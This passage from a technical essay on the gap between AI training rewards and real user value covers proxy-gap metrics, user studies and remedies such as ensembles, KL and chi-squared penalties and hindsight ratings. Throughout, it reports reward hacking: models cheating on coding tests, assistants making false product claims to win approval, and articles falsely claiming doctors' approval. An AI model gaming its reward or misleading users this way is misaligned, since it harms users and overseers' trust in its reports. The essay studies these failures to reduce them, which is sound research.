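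Anyone who wants to overrule users' approval has to show that users later regret what they approved of, and that the proposed substitute predicts their later judgement better than the thumbs-up did. Disapproval from researchers or forum readers is not enough. Cheng and colleagues collected their ratings straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how many participants later wished the assistant had challenged them.

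Those who want to train on user approval have to show that users would still approve after learning what the model did and what resulted. They have to show this for the users who are easiest to mislead as well as on average, and for a model that has already learned to seek a thumbs-up.

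## How can the gap be measured?

The difference between the training objective J and the user objective V is usually meaningless as a measure of the gap, because the two have different units. If J is a reward model's average score, adding 10 to every score raises J − V by 10 without changing which policy is best.

Subtracting one score from another makes sense only when both measure the same thing, as when Zhou and colleagues compared an agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. Expressing a proxy score and a user success rate as percentages doesn't make them comparable. Suppose a developer saves three versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A language-model judge gives them proxy scores of 60, 75 and 85 out of 100, and 50%, 58% and 54% of their users succeed at what they set out to do. The differences are 10, 17 and 31. A stricter judge that gave every checkpoint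 30 points less would change them to −20, −13 and 1. The third checkpoint would then seem to have almost no gap, although its users succeed less often than those of the second.

### Regret, transfer and ranking

Three other measures avoid this problem:

- *Regret* is the value lost by choosing a model by its proxy score. The developer would pick the third checkpoint, so the regret is 58 − 54 = 4 points.
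- *Transfer* is the change in V per unit change in J. It is 8/15, or 0.53, between the first and second checkpoints, and −4/10, or −0.4, between the second and third.
- *Ranking disagreement* is the share of pairs that J and V put in opposite orders. Here it is one pair in three, because only the second and third checkpoints change places.

Regret matters most to someone choosing a model, but it depends on the candidates. If training had stopped at the second checkpoint, regret would have been zero with the same proxy. Transfer shows when further training stops helping, which can't be seen from the average over the whole run (4/25, or 0.16). But transfer changes with the scale of J, so it can only be compared between models scored by the same proxy. Ranking disagreement ignores the size of the differences between models, so swapping two that users can barely tell apart counts as much as swapping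 the best and the worst.

The experiment by Suh and colleagues gives a rough example of transfer. The assistant trained with the plain role-play simulator gained 20.0 points on that simulator's scores, and people preferred it to the original assistant 50.6% of the time. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained 20.2 points on the same scores, and people preferred it to the original 58.1% of the time. If we count each percentage point above 50% as a one-point gain in V, transfer was 0.03 for the first assistant and 0.40 for the second.

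All three measures need an estimate of V, which is noisy. With 200 users per checkpoint, each success rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so an estimated regret of 4 points could easily be due to chance. Estimated regret is also too high on average, because the checkpoint with the highest estimate often ranks first by chance. If all three checkpoints were equally good, the highest estimate would still exceed the chosen checkpoint's by about 3 points on average. A developer can avoid this bias by using half the users to find the best checkpoint and the other half to measure its lead over the chosen one.

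### How far apart are two rewards?

Some researchers compare reward functions directly, without training a policy on them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that judging a reward by the policy trained on it can mislead, because training may fail even with a good reward, and the test may not expose the mistakes in a bad one. In an example adapted from the paper, a user prefers 400 words to 600 and 600 to 900, but the learned reward ranks them 400, 900, 600. The policy writes 400 words, so the mistake doesn't show. If an editor later insists on at least 500 words, the same reward ranks 900 first, although the user would prefer 600.

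The numerical distance between two rewards is also a poor measure of the gap. Suppose three drafts are really worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. One reward model scores them 5, 3 and 1, which is the true reward on a different scale. Another scores them 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, which is much closer to the true values but gives the wrong draft the highest score.

Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. It first removes *potential shaping*, meaning bonuses that the reward later takes back. For instance, a reward might add 0.3 once the assistant has learned who the readers are, and subtract 0.3 when it delivers the article. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the total stays the same. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over some chosen collection of situations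 and actions, the *coverage distribution*. The distance is

D = √( (1 − ρ)/2 ),

which is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly and 1 for opposites. In the example with three drafts, the first reward model is at distance 0 from the truth and the second at distance 0.5.

A small distance limits the regret from optimising the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues proved that

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

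where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. K is the largest factor by which an optimised policy makes any situation more common than it is in the coverage distribution. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.9. Total reward then lies between −10 and 10, so regret can't exceed 20 anyway. With D = 0.01 and K = 1, the bound is 1.6, which is informative. But optimisation can make K very large. In the earlier example of health articles, training raised the share with a false claim from 0.1% to 96%. If the coverage distribution consisted of the starting model's articles, K would be at least 960 and the bound 1,536.

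Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, found that EPIC's bound is also weak because it is relative to the size of the reward, not to how much of the reward a policy can influence. In an invented example, one reward gives 10 or −10 depending on the customer's mood in the next turn, which is random with even odds, plus 1 if the assistant asks a question. A second reward treats mood the same way but gives the extra 1 if the assistant doesn't ask. The two rewards favour opposite behaviour, but their EPIC distance is only about 0.05 because the random mood accounts for most of each reward.

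STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics first average over what might happen next, which cancels the customer's mood, and then put both rewards on the same scale. The two rewards in the example then come out as opposites. Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, since in some environments a policy's actions make no difference. STARC metrics avoid this problem by accounting for how the particular environment responds.

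In tests on small random environments, with 49,152 pairs of rewards, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. Estimates are less reliable in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is zero, had an estimated distance of about 0.90, probably because sampling noise can only increase the estimate. The estimates still put four rewards in the expected order, so they are more useful for comparing rewards than for calculating regret.

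These distances take little compute, but they need a true reward to compare with, and nobody has one for users. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a reward trained on a large body of human data as a stand-in. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.2 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.3 of the true reward, but someone still has to establish the 0.1. STARC metrics also depend on how the environment responds, and in a conversation the environment is the user. A STARC distance computed with simulated users would therefore be affected by the simulator's faults.

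### Do reward-model benchmarks predict anything?

Developers more often compare reward models by their accuracy on a public benchmark such as RewardBench. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". It stands in for the quality of the policy that the reward model would be used to train, and that quality is itself judged by a measure that stands in for value to users.

Researchers can validate such a benchmark by training a policy with each of several reward models, changing nothing else, and checking whether higher benchmark scores go with better policies. The later benchmarks Preference Proxy Evaluations and RewardBench 2 were checked against trained policies. This is an improvement, but each reward model requires a training run and an evaluation, and supplies only one data point. If ten reward models gave a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05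 to 0.89. The result also applies only to the starting model and training method used, and Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model depends on which language model is being trained. Even a benchmark that correlates highly with policy quality may only separate poor reward models from good ones, without helping a developer choose between the best two.

Benchmarks made of single replies can also miss what matters in conversation. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained one reward model on about 73,000 ordinary preference pairs and another on the same pairs plus 31,000 pairs of synthetic conversations. In each synthetic pair, one assistant had received altered instructions that made its replies worse at every turn. When each reward model chose among candidate replies throughout a three-turn conversation, a judge preferred the conversations chosen by the model trained with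 the extra data. The extra data did not reduce accuracy on RewardBench, which tests single replies, but the scores there gave no reason to expect this improvement.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, and it had also written both sides of the extra training conversations and simulated the user in the test. The second reward model may have learned what makes a conversation better or just what Gemini rates highly.

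### Judges from outside the training loop

A *held-out* judge or simulator is one that was not used in training. Replacing the original evaluator with a held-out one takes little work and shows whether a gain depended on the original's quirks. When Suh and colleagues changed the simulator, for example, about 40% of one assistant's gain disappeared.

Two judges can share a weakness, though, particularly if their developers trained them on similar text. For example, both might score long, confident answers too highly. A judge that can run the program or read the user's full brief is a better check than another model with the same information as the first. The developer also has to avoid using the held-out judge to make decisions. A developer who tries twenty checkpoints and releases the one that judge scores highest has started to optimise against it too.

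### Value against effort

Most of these methods produce one number per policy, which doesn't show how much work the user did. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes plotting the value of the result against the user's effort as a conversation goes on. A good collaborator's curve should keep rising while the user is still willing to contribute.

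The curve yields three numbers. *Overall utility* is the value of the best result reached at any point. *Refinement gain* is the difference in value between that result and the first draft. *Usability drop* is the value a user loses by quitting after a set number of rounds without progress instead of continuing to the end.

In the experiment, language-model agents planned trips with a simulated user who had private preferences. A plan's score was the average of two pass rates, one for common sense and one for the user's constraints. Each round counted as one unit of effort. A one-stage agent chose its next action directly, while a two-stage agent first decided whether to involve the user. The table gives the results for two of the four models.

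| Agent | Working alone | First plan | Final plan | Best plan | Usability drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet, one-stage | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.138 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet, two-stage | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.232 |
| GPT-4o, one-stage | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.507 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o, two-stage | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.544 | 0.194 |

The two Claude agents' best plans look equally good, but an impatient user would lose much more with the two-stage version. An evaluation of finished plans would not have shown this difference. GPT-4o's final plans were slightly worse when it collaborated than when it worked alone.

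Refinement gain can never be negative, because it compares the first plan with the best one, which may be the first plan itself. For five of the eight combinations of model and agent that Shen and colleagues tested, the final plan was on average slightly worse than the first, yet all eight had a positive refinement gain. Users get the full gain only if they recognise the best plan and stop there. Counting rounds is also a crude way to measure effort, since answering yes or no counts as much as checking a seven-day itinerary.

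Newer benchmarks also score the outcome and the collaboration separately, but some then combine the two scores in ways that lose information. *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, multiplies an agent's task success rate by its collaboration score, so that success can't make up for ignoring the user. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its tasks and collaborates well in half. The product is 0.25, but the share of tasks in which it did both could be anything from 0 to 0.5. *AcCoRD* (2026) avoids this by combining the scores within each conversation. An outcome scores 0.75 if it achieves the user's goal and satisfies three of her four preferences, and 0 if it misses the goal, however many preferences it satisfies.

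### Measuring what happens to the person

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) made an early case for evaluating interactions with real people. Its framework, HALIE, distinguishes the final output from the process, the user's own view from a third party's, and quality from preference. These distinctions give eight combinations, and ordinary benchmarks cover only one, a third party's view of the output's quality.

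One study collected 1,015 records of people using four language models for conversation, quiz questions, crosswords, summaries and metaphors. In the quiz, people answered multiple-choice questions and could query one of the models as often as they liked.

| Model | Correct answers with the model's help | Minutes per question | Queries per question | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 1.36 | 1.78 | 4.60 |
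| Jumbo | 54% | 1.67 | 2.32 | 3.26 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 1.77 | 2.57 | 3.84 |
| Davinci | 48% | 2.09 | 2.66 | 3.52 |

In two of the six pairs of models, the model with higher accuracy was rated less helpful. Jumbo's users got more answers right than TextBabbage's or Davinci's, but they rated it the least helpful. The accuracy differences in those pairs are 2 and 6 points, with a standard error of about 4, so either could be due to chance.

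The crossword task gave clearer evidence. Users found TextDavinci much more helpful than the other models, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles. On another, people did worse with either of the two instruction-tuned models. Lee and colleagues suggest that fluent, confident mistakes can seem helpful. In the metaphor task, different measures of effort favored different models. People changed TextDavinci's suggestions least, but they finished sooner and made fewer queries with Davinci.

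In the best-known result, TextBabbage was the worst model at answering nutrition questions alone but the most helpful to people answering them. Each category had only six questions, so this is weak evidence about nutrition. Lee and colleagues also say that such reversals were a minority of cases, and the model that was best overall alone was usually the best assistant. The models are several generations old, but the method has held up better than the rankings because it measures what people achieve with a model and how much effort it takes them.

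### How to design a study with people

Suppose a developer wants to know whether rewarding whole conversations produces a better writing assistant than rewarding single replies. She trains two copies of one model with the same data and amount of training, so that only the reward differs. She also gives them the same interface. A study could then proceed as follows:

1. Recruit people who already have something to write, and have them describe it before they know which assistant they will get.
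2. Assign each person an assistant at random, without saying which one it is.
3. Let each person hold their own conversation and stop whenever they like.
4. Record whether they used the document and how independent readers rate it, along with the minutes spent and the number of words read and typed.
5. Ask them again two weeks later, after the document has done its job or failed to.

The initial description stops people from adjusting the task to suit the assistant. Separate conversations avoid a weakness of Suh's study, in which participants held one conversation with both assistants. People are free to stop when they want, whereas CollabLLM's participants had to complete at least eight exchanges. The second survey is needed because people's judgement can change later, as in the flight example.

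The developer should also choose in advance which outcome will decide the comparison. If she records ten independent outcomes and the assistants are equally good, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

Small differences require large studies. Suppose that people compare the two assistants and really prefer the new one 54% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50%, the study needs about

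[ 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.54 × 0.46) ]² / 0.04² ≈ 1,220

independent comparisons. A true preference of 58% would need about 300, and one of 52% about 4,900. If each comparison takes two 20-minute sessions, 1,220 of them take more than 800 hours.

Comparisons from the same person are correlated, because someone who dislikes bullet points will dislike them every time. With m comparisons per person and a correlation of r between them, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With m = 5 and r = 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the study needs about 2,200 comparisons from 440 people. This may still be cheaper than asking each person for one comparison, because it takes fewer people.

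Comparing success rates between separate groups is even harder. In the three-checkpoint example, the developer would need about 2,400 users for each of the two checkpoints being compared to detect the difference between 58% and 54%. Few of the studies discussed so far had close to that many users, so when one of them finds no difference, a difference of a few percentage points usually remains possible.

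### Developers who felt faster

Asking people how much an assistant helped them would be much cheaper, but their answers can be wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI tools.

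Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had forecast a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning 38%.

The trial paid programmers about $74,000, for roughly 490 hours at $150 an hour, and the estimate was still imprecise: the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues emphasise that the setting was unusual because the programmers knew their projects very well and the projects had high standards. They do not claim that AI slows programmers down elsewhere, or that later tools would have the same effect.

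The trial compared having AI tools with not having them, so it doesn't measure the effect of any particular training reward. It matters here because users were wrong about the direction of an effect in their own reports. The programmers had been asked about time, so their answers were wrong even though V may also depend on other things, such as a programmer's preference for slower work that is less tiring.

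METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. But METR (2026) considers these data unreliable, mainly because more programmers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. METR thinks this probably makes the measured speedup too small.

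Suppose AI saves half of all programmers 40% of their time and the other half 5%, for an average of 22.5%. If four fifths of the first group refuse to join a trial, the average saving among the remaining programmers is about 11%. The refusals show that programmers value the tools, but not how much time the tools save. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that AI probably speeds programmers up more in early 2026 than it did a year before, and that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025. The finding that people misjudged their own speed doesn't depend on the tools slowing them down, though nobody has shown that they misjudge it as badly now.

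### What can usage logs reveal?

Logs of ordinary use don't require recruiting participants, and the people in them have real goals, but the logs rarely record whether those goals were met. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025) try to infer this without human labels or a language-model judge.

One method uses a collection of conversations, most of which achieved their purpose. It adds a special marker to the end of each one and trains a language model to predict the last reply and the marker. When given a new conversation that is complete, the model should predict the marker. If it predicts further messages instead, the conversation probably stopped early, and those messages suggest what remained to be done. A separate measure generates likely alternatives to a reply as a branching tree. Many branches mean that the assistant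 was uncertain, perhaps because the user left something out.

Soroka and colleagues made most of their incomplete test examples by cutting finished conversations short at a random point. This is a fair test of whether the method detects a missing ending, but many failed conversations have an ending. The woman whose assistant falsely confirmed her flight would thank it and leave, and another user might give up politely. Both conversations would look complete. The method also assumes that each conversation has one goal and that most conversations succeed, so it can't reveal a fault that affects most users.

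Logs have a selection problem, because people who find an assistant useless stop appearing in them. If a quarter of users leave after a bad update, the average conversation among the rest may even improve. A developer can reduce this problem by giving the update to a random half of users and counting everyone in both halves, including those who leave. The comparison shows the update's effect on whatever the log records, but not on what happens after the user closes the window.

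### Is every measure just another proxy?

Task success, minutes saved, a blind reader's rating and the user's verdict two weeks later are all proxies for V. A sceptic could conclude that measuring the gap only replaces one proxy with another, and that nobody can tell whether the new one is better.

A check can be imperfect and still useful, as long as it goes wrong for different reasons from the thing it checks. For example, a tape measure that is slightly too long can still expose a badly wrong guess about the width of a room.

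Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose two measures each pick the worse of two assistants 20% of the time, and each assistant is equally likely beforehand to be the better one. If the measures' errors are independent, they are both wrong in only about 6% of the cases where they agree. Suppose instead that half of each measure's errors come from a shared flaw that makes all the measures wrong together in 10% of comparisons, and the other errors are independent. Two measures that agree are then both wrong about 14% of the time, and adding a third that agrees doesn't reduce this.

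Gleave and colleagues suggest that reward models trained with different methods or data are more likely to be correct if they turn out to be similar. This is reasonable if the data are independent. But if the models all learned from the same contractors' comparisons, their similarity shows only that the methods extracted the same information, not that the contractors knew what users wanted.

Measures of different kinds are more convincing together. Software tests, completion times, blind readers' ratings and the user's later verdict are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so if all four show that one assistant is better, its advantage is unlikely to come from a quirk of any one measure. They can still all miss the same harm. Shen and colleagues describe a student who uses an assistant to finish her maths homework. The answers are right, the work is quick and she is pleased, but she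 hasn't learned the material and does badly in later tests. No measure taken at the time would have revealed this.

V may not even exist as a single number. Lambert notes that the theorem behind utility functions assumes that people's preferences meet certain conditions, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real preferences can violate these conditions, and they change over time and with how a question is worded. So when a user's later verdict differs from her first, part of the difference may be a change of mind rather than measurement error.

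This is a good reason to report results, effort and later judgements separately. If the second of the three checkpoints does better than the third on all of these measures, the developer can choose it without deciding how to weigh one measure against another. If the third saves users ten minutes but gives them slightly worse articles, someone has to decide whether the time saved is worth the drop in quality, even if more data makes both figures more precise.

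## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

A developer who finds a gap can limit how far training optimizes the model for a flawed reward, or collect better feedback to build the reward from. She can also train the model to find out during the conversation what the user wants, or change the interface so that the user can explain it more easily. Each remedy addresses a different cause of the gap, and each has drawbacks.

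### Stopping before the reward breaks down

The easiest remedy is to optimise less, through a KL penalty or early stopping. Both methods give up some improvement and leave in place any faults the starting model already had.

Early stopping also requires the developer to know when to stop, which she can't learn from a proxy score that is still rising. Deng and colleagues offer a partial solution for coding tasks, where a program can detect known loopholes. Their simulator, SimHack, tracks how likely the model is to solve, cheat on or fail each training problem. It estimates how these probabilities change from a few small training runs, then predicts when the model will cheat in at least half of its sampled solutions in a new run.

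The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights and used it to predict runs of a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset of cheating was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for a prediction based on five real runs of the larger model. SimHack also helped them order the training problems so that the model trained 96.6% longer before cheating took over. But this didn't remove the loopholes, and the method needs a detector for the cheating it predicts, so it couldn't have warned the developer about 900-word newsletter articles that nobody had thought to count as a failure.

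### Several reward models instead of one

Another approach is to make the reward harder to exploit. A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Their scores should differ more on unfamiliar replies than on familiar ones, so the developer can treat a large difference as a sign that the reward may be unreliable.

Suppose five reward models all give one newsletter draft 0.6. Four of them give a second draft 0.4, and the fifth gives it 1.9 because of some quirk. The second draft has the higher average, 0.7, so training on the average would push the model towards it. *Worst-case optimisation* scores each draft by its lowest reward, so the first draft ranks higher, by 0.6 to 0.4. *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the second draft's variance of 0.36 reduces its score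 to 0.7 − 0.18 = 0.52, while the first draft has no variance and stays at 0.6.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in a set-up like Gao's, with a 7-billion-weight reward model as the gold standard. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score never fell with either cautious rule, even at 12,500 samples, while the plain average overoptimised when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and 70% to 75% higher when they were noisy. These percentages depend on where the gold scale's zero is set, so the absence of a decline is more informative.

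Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. An ensemble therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point before the reward becomes unreliable.

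Ensembling fails when all the reward models make the same mistake. If the annotators liked subheadings, all five models will reward subheadings, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the score is reliable. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) describes several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent, because every member had similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but separate pretraining is far more expensive.

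Running several reward models also takes more compute than running one. Developers can reduce the difference by having the models share most of a network, but the more they share, the more likely they are to make the same errors. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single network with three output layers reached about the same gold scores as three separate reward models, and needed one pass through the data instead of three. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which giving each model its own small set of extra weights worked better than giving it only its own output layer.

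### What does correlation with the true reward guarantee?

The penalties above are rules of thumb, whereas *Correlated Proxies* derives a penalty from a definition of a reasonable proxy. A proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if their correlation is r > 0 over the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. For single replies, this means that the starting model's replies with higher proxy scores tend to be better. The proxy can be completely wrong about replies that the starting model never writes.

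Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan say that *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the starting policy. Their example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars try to shorten everyone's journey. Average speed is a good proxy under normal driving. But cars trained to raise it learned to block the slip roads, so motorway traffic moved freely while cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

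The guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far a new policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. For single replies it is

χ² = E[ π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) − 1 ],

averaged over the new policy's replies. Let P be the gain in average proxy reward and T the gain in average true reward, each in units of its standard deviation under the starting policy. Then

T ≥ ( P − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ) / r.

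Suppose r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If training raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 4, the bound would be about −0.38, so the true reward might have fallen. A developer therefore gets the best guarantee by maximising the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

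P cannot exceed √χ² for any policy, so the bound is positive only if the policy achieves more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of the largest proxy gain possible at that distance. This fraction is 60% when r = 0.8 but 95% when r = 0.3, which leaves little room for imperfect training.

Chi-squared (χ²) divergence grows much faster than KL when a policy starts producing replies that used to be very rare. In the heavy-tailed example from Kwa and colleagues' work, errors that used to occur once in 10¹⁵ replies now occur once in 10,000, which raises the policy's average reward by 15. The KL divergence is only 0.0024 nats, but χ² is about 10 million. The penalty λ√χ² is roughly 2,700, far more than the 15 points gained, so training with this penalty would not make the change.

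The other proposed change matters when a policy takes many steps. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in each situation. The new penalty compares their visit counts, so it also accounts for which situations the policies reach. One test simulated blood sugar control with a proxy that included the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time made choices close to the starting policy's, but it left the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

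The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method (higher is better).

| | Chat replies | Blood sugar (thousands) | Pandemic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| KL on visit counts | – | −48.9 | −11.73 |
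| Chi-squared on visit counts | – | −47.6 | −11.17 |

For blood sugar, nearly all the improvement came from using visit counts, and the choice between KL and chi-squared made little difference. For chat replies, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent because each episode ends after one reply. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL there, but the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27). The case for visit counts should be stronger when developers train on whole conversations, though none of these tests involved one.

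The best penalty weights were chosen using the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. She could instead estimate r by asking users to rate some of the starting model's replies. Random errors in their ratings would make the estimate too low and the penalty too strong, which is a fairly safe mistake. But if the users and the reward model share a bias, such as a taste for flattery, the estimate will be too high. The guarantee is also weak, because it only compares the result with the starting policy. A model could satisfy it and still be well past the point where more training stopped helping. The chat test also used a larger reward model in place of people again.

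### Repeated chords in live music

Developers can sometimes describe part of what is wrong with a high-scoring output, namely that it doesn't look like anything a person would make. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025; a different team from CollabLLM's) uses this idea to train a model that plays chords while a musician improvises a melody. The model has to choose each chord before hearing the melody note that goes with it.

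Training only on written scores led to exposure bias, because finished scores contain few mistakes. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for chords that fit the melody, gave the model practice in recovering from its own mistakes. But even with a KL penalty, the model learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything. The music was harmonious but dull, and musicians felt less in control.

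The researchers therefore trained a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the model's chord sequences from those in the dataset. If the discriminator gives a sequence y a probability D(y) of being real, the model receives an extra reward of

−log(1 − D(y)).

A sequence that looks 90% likely to be real gets a reward of 2.3, and one that looks 10% likely gets 0.1. Repetitive sequences are easy to recognize as generated, so they get a low reward. A varied sequence that ignores the melody scores low on the original reward, so the model has to do well on both rewards.

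If the discriminator gets too good, it rejects everything the model produces and the model learns nothing from it. To prevent this, the researchers updated the discriminator after a short warm-up only when the model's recent extra reward averaged more than 1.0, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. They tested the system with simulated partners and live with 12 expert musicians. They report that it produced more varied and harmonious chords, adapted faster to the melody and gave the musicians a greater sense of control than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

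The test with musicians is valuable because users want a sense of control, and no automatic score measures it. However, the extra reward favors resemblance to existing music for its own sake, so it would discourage an unusual progression that a musician might have loved. A similar reward for text could teach a model to write at length, because much existing writing is long-winded.

### Fresh comparisons

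If a reward model fails on replies unlike those in its training data, the developer can collect new comparisons between the current policy's replies and retrain the reward model on them. In the example of health articles that falsely claim doctors' approval, only about 2 of 1,000 comparisons between the starting model's articles would pair an article that makes the claim with one that doesn't. Once training has raised the share of articles with the claim to 13%, about 226 would, and annotators who know the claim is false could correct the reward. At 96%, the number falls to about 77 because in most pairs both articles make the claim. It is therefore useful to collect new comparisons during training, not only at the end.

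Collecting fresh comparisons requires annotators to keep working for as long as the model trains. It is also hard to say how much of the benefit comes from their new judgements, because in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, sampling fresh replies helped even though a fixed preference model judged them. Fresh comparisons can't correct an error that annotators don't notice. If annotators believe the claim about doctors, each new round will reward it again.

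### Judging with hindsight

A different repair changes what raters know when they judge. In the flight example, the woman's immediate rating rested on a guess about what would follow, and the assistant had influenced that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, let raters see a simulated outcome first. (The name is short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.) For a shopping assistant, the method works as follows:

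1. A user with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products whose features she can't see.
2. She buys one of them or decides to buy nothing.
3. A simulator works out what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. A rater compares this whole episode with another and picks the better one.
5. The developer trains the assistant on these choices, with DPO or reinforcement learning.

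Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can make mistakes, as long as they are independent of what the assistant said. If the assistant claims that a television has 8K resolution, a rater giving immediate feedback may believe it, but the claim does not change the simulated outcome, so the assistant gains nothing by making it. This argument fails if the simulator reads the conversation and treats the assistant's claims as true, so the developer has to keep those claims out of the simulator's input.

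During training, a language model with 70 billion parameters served as the user, the simulator and the rater. Training on immediate ratings raised the simulated users' satisfaction but pushed their real benefit below zero, whereas training on hindsight ratings raised both. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people through Prolific, assigned half to each kind of assistant, and gave them requirements for products in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the assistant straight after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the assistant again, and chose whether to keep the item.

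| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The real benefit is −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a product that meets the requirement, it is the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid.

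A developer who looked only at the first row would have found the assistants about equally good. The 0.59 difference in real benefit is large, and with 100 people per assistant its 95% interval would run from about 0.38 to 0.80. That calculation treats participants as independent, although they all saw the same ten scenarios, with replies that Liang and colleagues had generated in advance. The study shows that hindsight training did better than training on immediate ratings, but not how much it improved on the untrained model, which the study didn't include.

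Shopping suits the method unusually well because a single fact determines whether the purchase was a mistake. To warn the woman about the evening flight, the simulator would need information about how often airlines cancel such flights and how much the wedding matters to her. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulation. It is also hard to simulate how a man will feel in five years about leaving his job to paint.

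### Treating the user's goal as unknown

The methods described so far improve the reward before the model interacts with a user. An *assistance game* instead makes learning the user's goal part of the model's task. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The game has two players, a human H and an assistant R, who share a goal that only H knows.

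Each game begins with a random goal g, which H can see and R cannot. At every step t, both players observe the situation s and act. H follows a policy π_H(a_H | s, g), which depends on the goal. R follows a policy π_R(a_R | h), which depends only on the history h of situations and actions so far. Both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; g), so the two policies are together worth

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(s_t, a_H, a_R; g) ],

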